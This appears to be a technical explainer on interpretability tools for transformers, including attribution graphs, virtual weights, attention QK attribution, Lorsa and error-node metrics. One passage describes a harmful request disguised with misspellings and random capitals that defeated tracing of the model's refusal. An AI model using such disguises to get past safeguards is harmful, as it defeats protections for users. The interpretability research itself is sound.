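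One could extend the idea by computing a fixed weight for each head, placing the head's OV matrix between the decoder and encoder vectors. But every head, and every sequence of heads, would add another full set of weights. These weights would also be of limited use to a researcher who doesn't know when each head attends where.

### Interference

The more serious difficulty is that most virtual weights seem to be meaningless. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form nearly 50 trillion pairs across different layers. Each pair has a virtual weight, which is zero only if the two vectors are exactly perpendicular.

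Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute this to superposition. When a network compresses many features into few dimensions, it also compresses the connections between them. For example, five features in two dimensions can be spaced evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. If the network should pass each feature on only to its match in a later layer, the ideal weights are 1 for matching pairs and 0 for all others. But if the features are unit vectors, each is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the remaining two, so each later feature also receives weights of 0.31 from two of the wrong features and −0.81 from the other two.

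If only one feature is active at a time, with an activation of 1, a threshold slightly above 0.31 blocks all the unwanted signals, so the extra weights, known as interference weights, have no effect on the output. But a researcher who reads the weights directly will still find them, and they can be large.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for such weights in the 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features from their graphs of addition prompts and checked whether connected features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Many pairs never were, including a significant proportion of those with positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, since the pairs might be active together on rarer text. For negative weights, the absence of joint activity is even weaker evidence, because a strong negative weight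 may itself keep the target inactive.

For example, one feature in layer 13 promotes the names of games. Some of its strongest connections make sense, such as those to other features that promote games, but others link it to features about calendar dates, car design, peptides and oil refinement. Most of its strongest inputs are features that the researchers couldn't interpret or that have no clear connection with games.

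A later Anthropic note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP, and expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights. They could then remove individual weights and measure whether the model's predictions got better or worse.

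In one test case, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts an "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The note describes it as the first such weight demonstrated inside a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

Size alone is a poor way to tell useful weights from interference. The researchers found helpful and harmful weights at every size, although for some features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights were the helpful ones. They also found a feature for line breaks whose largest inputs through the residual stream came from the positions of tokens. These inputs looked important, but attention carried an opposite signal, and the two added up to a roughly constant value. An edge that combines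 both routes would reflect this cancellation, while a virtual weight covers only the route through the residual stream.

Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs. An edge is the weight multiplied by the source's activation, so an inactive source contributes nothing, however large its weights are. Inactive targets are also excluded, because the graph has no nodes for them. Some interference can still appear when two unrelated features are active on the same prompt, but the signal did reach the target on that prompt.

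### Correcting for how often features meet

To recover general connections, one can combine the virtual weights with statistics on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues first average the residual-stream contributions over a large body of text, counting only tokens on which the target is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so they also propose a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source i and a target j,

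TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) · V_ij

where E is the average over tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is.

For example, a target feature might have activations of 0, 4, 0 and 1 on four tokens. One source feature has a virtual weight of 3 and activations of 5, 0, 2 and 0. It is never active on the same token as the target, so its TWERA is 0. Another source has a virtual weight of 0.5 and activations of 0, 2, 0 and 2. The average product of its activations with the target's is 2.5, and the target's average activation is 1.25, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying this by the virtual weight gives a TWERA of 1, which ranks the second source above the first despite its smaller virtual weight.

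The correction works rather well for the feature that promotes games. Its strongest output connections are now to features for ultimate frisbee, Texas Hold'em, billiards, sudoku and similar games. Its inputs also improve and now include features for board games, card games and the word "play", but they also include features for "of", "in", "like" and the comma, which have little to do with games.

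The reason may be that, in the formula, a source that is active almost everywhere gets a large fraction with nearly every target. In the four-token example, a source with an activation of 60 on every token would need a virtual weight of only 0.02 to reach a TWERA of 1.2, higher than that of the source that is active exactly when the target is. Ameisen and colleagues did find many extremely small virtual weights with a strong TWERA. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on activation statistics, and that it changes which connections look important as well as removing large interference weights.

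TWERA can also miss inhibition. If a source feature suppresses the target so strongly that the two are never active together, their TWERA is 0, however important the suppression is. TWERA covers only connections through the residual stream, and its values depend on the text used to compute the averages.

In the one-layer model, the researchers could use a better measure, which estimates how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities. They describe TWERA as a proxy for this measure and found the two quite similar. When they removed the 70% of weights with the least effect, the model's loss rose by only 0.01 nats (a nat is the standard unit of this loss). Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Most virtual weights are therefore dispensable, at least in this model. But the helpful ones still outnumbered the parameters in the original transformer, so even a perfect filter would leave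 a great many weights to examine.

### Adding 36 and 59

Virtual weights are much easier to interpret within a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it arrived at 95. In arithmetic, one can test a feature on every possible input, so they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis.

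The graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, some features respond to a number ending in 6 or 9. They feed a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature feeds another for sums ending in 5. Features on the other paths respond to approximate values, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and lead to features for sums around 92. Near the end, the paths combine in features for sums ending in 95.

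Ameisen and colleagues use the term "lookup table features" for features that respond to particular pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The model needs some intermediate step of this kind because the contributions to a feature's input are added together. Suppose a feature received its input directly from the two numbers and was active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its preactivations on these two sums would have the same total as its preactivations on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are involved. If the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too. A feature therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also responding to some wrong sums.

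To see how far this circuit applies beyond one prompt, the researchers examined the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. With this restriction, most of the connections made sense. The feature for 6 plus 9 feeds the features active on 36 + 59 and also others for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on. These other features have no nodes in the graph for 36 + 59 because they are inactive there, but they would matter for 16 + 9 or 26 + 39. The feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds many lookup table features, including those for 9 plus 9 and 0 plus 9. The feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from features for other pairs of digits whose sum ends in 5, such as 4 plus 1 and 8 plus 7.

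Restricting the features removes the millions that play no part in addition, along with most of the interference. It probably also helps that most of the computation takes place at the "=" token. Features at the same position can connect through the residual stream, the only route that virtual weights describe. Attention brings the two numbers to the "=" token, so a map of virtual weights leaves out that step.

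Few other subjects offer as complete a set of test cases as addition. Even there, the researchers made many mistakes when they labeled features from ordinary text alone. They mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one about sums ending in 5, because a 5 often followed the places where it was active. They had some success elsewhere. For example, the global inputs to "harmful request" features in Haiku included features for specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found the global connections between features rather hard to understand.

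## What frozen attention patterns leave unexplained

Unlike a map of virtual weights, an attribution graph includes the step that brings 36 and 59 to the "=" token. But because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the heads at "=" attended to the two numbers rather than to "calc" or "+". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the edges capture what a head copies (its OV circuit) but not why it attends where it does (its QK circuit).

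A head's output at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j. If a feature changes the residual stream at position k by a small vector δ, this output changes by

A_ik W_O W_V δ + Σ_j ΔA_ij W_O W_V x_j

The first term is the change in what the head copies from position k. The second comes from changes in the attention weights, ΔA_ij, which alter how much the head copies from each position it attends to. Freezing the attention pattern sets every ΔA_ij to zero, so the edge weights contain only the first term.

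The second term can be large. Suppose a head at the last token has attention scores of 2 and 0 for two earlier tokens, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head would contribute 10 to some target feature if it attended only to the first token and nothing if it attended only to the second, so the target receives 8.8. Now suppose that one feature at the last token supplies the whole score of 2. Without that feature, both weights would be 0.5 and the target would receive only 5. The feature is responsible for 3.8 of the target's input, but the graph has no edge for this effect and attributes all 8.8 to the first token.

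### Prompts where the choice of position matters most

In the attribution graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output "DAG". This seems odd, because the model has to recognize that the N is already there and continue with the D of "Digital". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend. The graph can't be used to check this, because a word that only affected attention and a word that did nothing would both have edges near zero.

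The omission is more damaging when attention performs most of the computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Anthropic, revisits two such failures. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which the start of an earlier sequence recurs and the model predicts the token that followed it the first time. The original graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". The edge shows that the model outputs "Sally" because some heads attended to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why they attended to that token rather than another.

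The second failure involves a multiple-choice question. Haiku is asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". The graph traces this answer to "B" features at the token "B", either directly or through features that promote saying "B". This path omits the model's knowledge of history, which affected the answer by directing attention to one of the options. A model that always chose the second option could have produced the same edge.

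Kamath and colleagues say that on many prompts the missing information makes the graphs useless.

### Why attention scores are harder to trace

The contributions to a feature's preactivation add up, so each source has its own share. An attention score is instead the product x_q^T W_QK x_k, where x_q comes from the attending position (the query side), x_k comes from the position it might attend to (the key side), and W_QK is W_Q^T W_K. If x_q and x_k are both sums of features, multiplying them out gives one term for every pair:

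a_i a_j (v_i^T W_QK v_j)

Here a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a query-side feature, and a_j and v_j are those of a key-side feature. Each term belongs to a pair of features and is zero if either one is inactive.

Take an invented example with two features on each side, in which each cell gives the contribution of a pair:

| Query side | Key side: "title before a name" | Key side: "family" | Total |
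|---|---|---|---|
| "First name" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Start of a clause" | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1 | 3.4 |

Removing "first name" lowers the score by 3, and removing "title before a name" lowers it by 2.4. These effects add up to 5.4, more than the whole score of 3.4, because both include the loss of the same pair, which is worth 3. The marginal total of 0.4 for "start of a clause" is also misleading. It looks negligible, but it is the sum of a positive and a negative interaction, each larger in magnitude than 0.4.

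The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for one query position and one key position. A 20-token prompt has 210 query-key position pairs, counting each token's attention to itself, so there are about two million terms per head.

The count may overstate the practical problem, because a few terms can dominate a score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a toy model, a score breaks down into a few components only when the tokens contain a pair of features that the head responds to. In a Pythia model, this sparsity generally increased during training in several heads known to help complete sentences with the right name.

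A complete account of one score doesn't explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other positions. If the head in the example can attend to only one other position, a score of 3.4 receives about 97% of the attention when the other score is 0, and about 1% when it is 8. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" may therefore also require explaining why it didn't attend to "visiting".

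Another difficulty is that heads share work. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. By analogy with neurons, they suppose that one head can take part in several unrelated operations, and that several heads can jointly perform one. They cite an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 small that failed for more than 90% of them, and an artificial example in which two heads implement five operations. If so, the attention pattern of any one head reflects only part of the operation a researcher wants to explain, mixed with parts of others.

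### Attributing scores to pairs of features

Some attribution graphs from 2026, including those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge*, still don't explain the attention scores. Kamath and colleagues explain them with a method they call QK attribution. They train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream of each layer and write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the score gives a term for each of the feature pairs described above, plus terms that involve the bias or the error. These terms sum exactly to the score, and a researcher reads them in order of size.

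If the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the method first replaces the normalization with a linear approximation. Many recent models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to a token's position, so the attention scores depend partly on positional information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues believe they can extend the method to these models, but they describe it only for models without rotary embeddings.

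A researcher also needs to know which heads' scores to examine. In a transcoder graph, an edge can sum over billions of paths through heads in different layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge connects adjacent layers and passes through at most one head at a time. The part of an edge that runs through head h is its head loading:

a_s a_t (v_t^T O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(p_s, p_t)

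The activations and directions belong to the source feature s and the target feature t, O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and the last factor is the head's attention weight between the two features' positions. The rest of the edge runs through the residual connection and the MLP.

This gives up one of the main benefits of transcoders, because the part of the edge that goes through the MLP is no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues tried adding features for the attention layers instead, using either a transcoder that reads from several tokens at once or SAEs trained on attention outputs. In both cases, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

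### How Haiku finds "Sally" and "B"

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the head loadings identified a small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions combined two heuristics, one for attending to any name and one for attending specifically to names of aunts and uncles.

The first "Sally" therefore had to contain the information that it was an aunt's name. An earlier set of heads copied this information from the preceding token, "Aunt". In these heads, query-side features for first names interacted with key-side features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Later heads then attended to "Sally" based on that information.

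To test the second step, the researchers selected roughly 3–10% of the model's heads and reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits, so the content available for copying stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features steer attention, a kind of effect that has no edge in the original graph.

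The researchers needed to change so many heads probably because other heads compensate. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start. When the researchers held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

Haiku completes "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side "Mary" features interact with features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The two groups interact little with one another. A ranking of single features would not show these two separate reasons for attending to "Sue", because it would omit which features interact.

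In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Part of the attention score came from the constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context, but they did so more strongly when the context required a multiple-choice answer. The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, and they report that the results support this mechanism.

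This still leaves unexplained how the model marked 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine information about 1945 with information about the end of World War II from the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the mechanism further.

### When different heads carry the same features

A third example shows that the choice of head can itself encode the answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it does.

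A feature for plausible properties led to the answer in the "yellow" prompt, and a feature for discordant statements led to it in the "red" prompt. Both received strong input from features at the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain why the two prompts activated different features. But the edge was carried by different attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads in the yellow case and discordance heads in the red case. An edge that sums over all the heads would hide this difference.

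The QK attributions explained the switch. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the pair "banana" and "red" did the opposite. When the researchers replaced some of the "yellow" signal with "red" on the query side of these heads, the heads' attention shifted accordingly and the answer changed to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" required a stronger intervention.

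The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Query-side features for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" or the "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23.

These results still treat the attention patterns as fixed. The head loadings use the recorded attention weights, and the QK attributions form a separate list next to each edge. A feature that influences attention appears in that list, but the method doesn't convert its effect on an attention score into an effect on the target feature. That would require tracing the change through the softmax and the competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions, including negative contributions, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Their case studies don't include the acronym prompt, so they don't show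 what "National" does there.

Other researchers break down the same scores into different units, though all of them still work with pairs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that explain why heads attend to particular tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the QK weights into subcomponents and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of them, so a researcher can select a few pairs and see how much of the attention pattern they produce. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the interactions into rules of the form "if a occurs and b comes later, make this output feature more or less likely".

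The labels on the heads also come from a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues warn that a head may play other roles on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying heads across a much wider range of text.

### Replacing the attention layers

QK attribution keeps the original heads, including any that perform several operations at once. He and colleagues, from the same Fudan group that developed transcoders for GPT-2, instead train a replacement for each attention layer. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, has thousands of heads, each of which writes in only one direction. At position i, a Lorsa head computes a single number:

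z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

A Lorsa head reads one direction w_v from each earlier token, averages the results using its own attention pattern to get z_i, and writes z_i times a fixed output vector. The layer keeps only the heads with the largest z_i, and training makes the sum of their outputs match the output of the original attention layer. A Lorsa head therefore resembles a transcoder feature that reads from many positions.

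| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token | Separate QK circuits | Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 | 2.25 million and 18 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 | 64 million and 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". It attends to an earlier "you" when the token before that "you" matches the current token, as when "thank" appears again after "thank you". In the original model, two heads in layer 5 share this operation almost equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to operations spread over several original heads. This gives some support to attention superposition, although the evidence depends on which units training produced.

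Lorsa also shows in more detail how numbers reach the "=" token. For "36+62=" in Llama, three heads carry the first number to that token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for the second number.

In automated tests on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

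Lorsa's weak point is the QK circuit. He and colleagues wanted each head to have its own small QK circuit, but performance dropped markedly when they reduced the circuit's dimension. They therefore kept the original dimension and made heads share QK circuits in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. All the heads in a group attend to the same positions and differ only in what they copy, and in some groups the heads have no clear connection in meaning, so whether one can understand each head separately is uncertain. In early attempts, they also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers the way two sets of heads do in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where one set prepares a token for the other to find.

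Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. It is trained only to match the original attention layer's output, and He and colleagues found that its QK circuits are not merely copies of the original ones. A correct explanation of why a Lorsa head attended to a token might therefore be wrong about the original model. Ordinary attribution graphs avoid this risk because they use the original model's attention patterns. They also reproduce attention outputs exactly, while Lorsa adds its own reconstruction error to that of the transcoders.

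The group, OpenMOSS, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders into "complete replacement models". In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, could generate attribution graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa heads appear as nodes next to transcoder features. For each head, the site lists the query-key feature pairs that contributed most to its attention, and the individual features that contributed most. The announcement gives no measurements of how well the combined model matches the original.

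These graphs still need a separate list for the QK side. A Lorsa head's activation is linear in the earlier features only if its attention pattern is held constant, so its incoming edges, like those in an ordinary graph, don't show how that pattern was formed.

Adding a dictionary for attention doesn't explain the attention patterns if the dictionary reads vectors computed after those patterns are applied. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head of an image model, but the encoders read the heads' outputs. These features can therefore describe what each head output but not why it attended to those positions.

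### Training the model to attend to less

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself by adding a gate to every connection between two tokens. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and key, and when it is closed, the head copies nothing along that connection. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value.

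On average, the retrained GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, or about five of the 2,080 available to each head in a 64-token text. Its target loss was 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 before retraining. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 before. The circuits for individual tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

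Draye and colleagues also built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. They say that dozens of attention components can influence a single edge in an ordinary model. Far fewer did after the extra training, which made it practical to identify the heads behind an edge without adding features at every layer.

An explanation of a model retrained for sparse attention applies to that model, which may not work the same way as the original. In a toy model trained on two-digit addition, the ordinary version spread information about each number over all the token positions, while the sparse-attention version used a much smaller circuit. Both gave the right answers, but a graph of the sparse version would be a poor guide to how the ordinary one works.

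## What error nodes and inactive features leave out

Attribution graphs can also omit important steps unrelated to attention. Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they can't be traced back to earlier nodes. The graph also has no nodes for inactive features, even when the model gave its answer because something kept them inactive.

### Where tracing stops

Error nodes have edges to later features and outputs but no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". The local replacement model holds each error term constant. In the original model, the MLP computed that part of its output from the residual stream, so that part depended on the prompt, but the graph doesn't show this dependence.

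The attribution graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" includes a feature that is active in discussions of basketball. Its largest input, 0.201, comes from an earlier basketball feature. It also gets input from the error nodes at the word "of" in every layer from 9 to 14. The largest of these inputs is −0.039, from layer 12, so something the transcoder missed in that layer reduced the basketball feature's activation. A researcher can't find out what it was, because an error node has no example texts to read and no inputs to trace back.

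A few small errors like this do little harm, since the rest of the graph still shows where most of the input came from. In the worst case, errors take up almost the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a harmful request disguised with misspellings and random capital letters, and the model refused it. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes at the request's tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

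They don't find this surprising, because the disguised text is unlike most of the text a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is trained on. The failure is still unfortunate, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text.

The researchers suggest larger CLTs, more training data, and extra training on the kind of text under study. Another option is to trace back from the error nodes. Edges into an error node would have to pass through the original MLP's neurons, so they would not be exact like the other edges. The error would remain uninterpretable, but a researcher might learn which tokens it came from.

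### Adding up every path

To say how much of a graph the errors account for, one first needs to know how much each node influences the output, including through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this in four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which each row is a target and each column is a source.
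3. Define the strength of a path as the product of its edges. The entries of A² then give the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on.
4. Add up the powers of A to get the influence matrix, B = A + A² + A³ + …

The sum is B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. It is finite because every edge leads to a later layer, so no path can continue forever and the powers of A eventually become zero.

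The row of B for an output shows how much each node influences that output. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the researchers average their rows, weighted by probability. In the cases they studied, fewer than three candidates covered 95% of the probability.

As an example, take a graph with one token embedding, one error node, one feature and one output. The edge weights are invented:

| Target | From the embedding | From the error node | From the feature |
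|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3 | −1 | – |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 6 |

After the first two steps, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the embedding and 0.25 from the error node. The output gets 0.2 from the embedding, 0.2 from the error node and 0.6 from the feature.

The embedding can influence the output directly or through the feature, so its influence is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. The error node's influence is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35, and the feature's is 0.6. The influences of embeddings and error nodes always add up to 1, because every path traced back from the output ends at a node without inputs, and only embeddings and error nodes have none.

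### Completeness and replacement

The replacement score is the share of total path strength that comes from paths starting at embeddings rather than at error nodes. It is 0.65 in the example.

The completeness score only considers the direct inputs of each node. For every feature and output, one calculates the share of its input that comes from features or embeddings, and then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the example, the share is 0.8 for the output and 0.75 for the feature. If the output has a weight of 1, the completeness score is

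(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.78

Ameisen and colleagues say that the completeness score gives more partial credit, while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. The gap between the two scores grows with path length, because errors can enter at every step. Suppose that every node gets 80% of its input from features or embeddings and 20% from errors. The completeness score is then 0.8 for paths of any length. If every path from an embedding has two edges, the replacement score is 0.8², or 0.64. With four edges, it is 0.41.

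Both scores use the absolute values of edges, so they don't distinguish promotion from inhibition. In the example, the error node's edge of −1 lowers the feature's preactivation from 3 to 2, but the scores count it as a quarter of the feature's input. The researchers mention setting negative edges to zero instead. The feature would then get all its input from the embedding, and the replacement score would rise from 0.65 to 0.80 without any change to the model or the transcoder. This version doesn't represent inhibition either, since it removes the inhibiting edge.

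Taking absolute values also prevents positive and negative inputs from canceling. The published inputs to the basketball feature include ten error nodes, three with positive edges totaling 0.043 and seven with negative edges totaling −0.093. Their combined effect on the feature is −0.05, but they add 0.136 to the sum of absolute values. The scores can therefore overstate the importance of errors.

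In another respect, the scores overstate how much of the computation is understood, because they count input from any feature as explained, even if nobody can interpret that feature. A replacement score of 1 would mean that the whole computation runs through features, but people might still not understand it. Ameisen and colleagues say their own interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. Some features in the group they labeled "Michael Jordan and celebrities" also respond to unrelated things, and one of them responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

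### Graphs from the two kinds of transcoder

A third measure, path length, describes how hard a graph is to follow. It is the average number of edges on the paths from the embeddings to the output, weighted by each path's strength. In the example, the embedding's direct path has strength 0.2 and its two-edge path has strength 0.45, so the average is (0.2 × 1 + 0.45 × 2) / 0.65, or about 1.7.

Ameisen and colleagues used these measures to compare graphs from a CLT with graphs from per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Both had 10 million features and replaced the MLPs of the same 18-layer model. They give these results for individual graphs:

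| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The researchers chose these two prompts as illustrations. For a broader comparison, they used 260 short passages of ordinary text, filtered in the same way as the prompts they used to test the replacement model. One passage, about patents, ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the model adds "coupled". On average, the prompt's influence again reached the output in fewer steps in the CLT graphs. Switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the completeness and replacement scores more than any other change they tried. Adding features also helped considerably, though with diminishing returns.

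In the single example, the two completeness scores are almost equal, so the CLT and the PLTs explained about the same share of each node's input. The replacement scores differ much more, and path length could account for nearly all of the difference. If every path had two edges and each step kept 80% of the strength, the replacement score would be 0.64. With four edges and 78% at each step, it would be 0.37. The actual path lengths for this prompt may differ from these, but lengths close to the other prompt's 2.3 and 3.7 would be enough to explain the gap. If so, the CLT did better because its paths had fewer steps where errors could enter, and its features were hardly better at explaining any one step.

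A replacement score goes up when a cross-layer transcoder skips steps, even when the original model takes them. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how many steps the model took, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to trace an output back to the prompt.

The CLT's replacement score also shows how much a modest reconstruction error can obscure. The error of this CLT is about 11.5% on average, yet 39% of the path strength in the example starts at error nodes. One reason is that reconstruction error is usually a ratio of squared lengths. An error of 11.5% then means that the missing vector is about a third as long as the MLP's output (the square root of 0.115 is 0.34), and edge weights depend on length, not on squared length. Errors also enter at many layers and positions, and the absolute values keep them from canceling. (The published graph is a pruned version.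 If the researchers calculated its score after pruning, the 39% also includes the features they removed.)

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that training could reduce the influence of error nodes without reducing the reconstruction error. The usual loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, but an error affects the graph only if it changes later features or the output. Training the whole replacement model together could shift the remaining errors to where they have less effect on both.

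### A comparison on image models

CLTs seem to have a smaller advantage in at least one other setting. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image model is a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats each one as a token. It also has a summary token, whose final vector represents the whole picture. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class whose name has the vector closest to this one.

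The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs, both with 128 active features per token in each layer. They then overwrote the outputs of all 12 MLPs with the reconstructions, without adding error terms, and measured how often the model still picked the right class:

| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
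| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 53.9% | 51.1% | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 80.5% | 80.9% |

When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs at all tokens, the PLTs did slightly better than the CLT on all three datasets. When they replaced only the outputs at the summary token, the CLT did better by less than half a percentage point. They conclude that the two types of transcoder behave very similarly.

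The experiment measured only final answers, so it does not contradict the results on attribution graphs. A CLT and a set of PLTs could preserve the same number of correct answers and still produce graphs with very different path lengths. But the ranking differs from that in the 18-layer language model, where the CLT replacement model matched the original model's top token more often than the PLT replacement model did.

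One possible explanation is that a CLT has less to merge in the image model. For each layer, Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much of the CLT's reconstruction came from that layer's own features and how much from earlier ones. At the patch tokens, most of it came from the layer's own features. A CLT that uses its cross-layer decoder vectors so little is almost the same as a set of PLTs, so one would expect similar results. At the summary token, much more of the reconstruction came from earlier layers. The explanation is tentative because these measurements come from a version of CLIP with smaller patches than the one in the table, but it suggests that the benefit of a CLT depends on how much computation the layers of a particular model share or repeat.

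### Pruning the graph

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges, too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two steps. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the most influential ones until these account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalized weight by its target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for about 98% of the total.

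These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

The completeness score can measure what pruning costs if one counts the removed nodes as errors. The researchers illustrate this with another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

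| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
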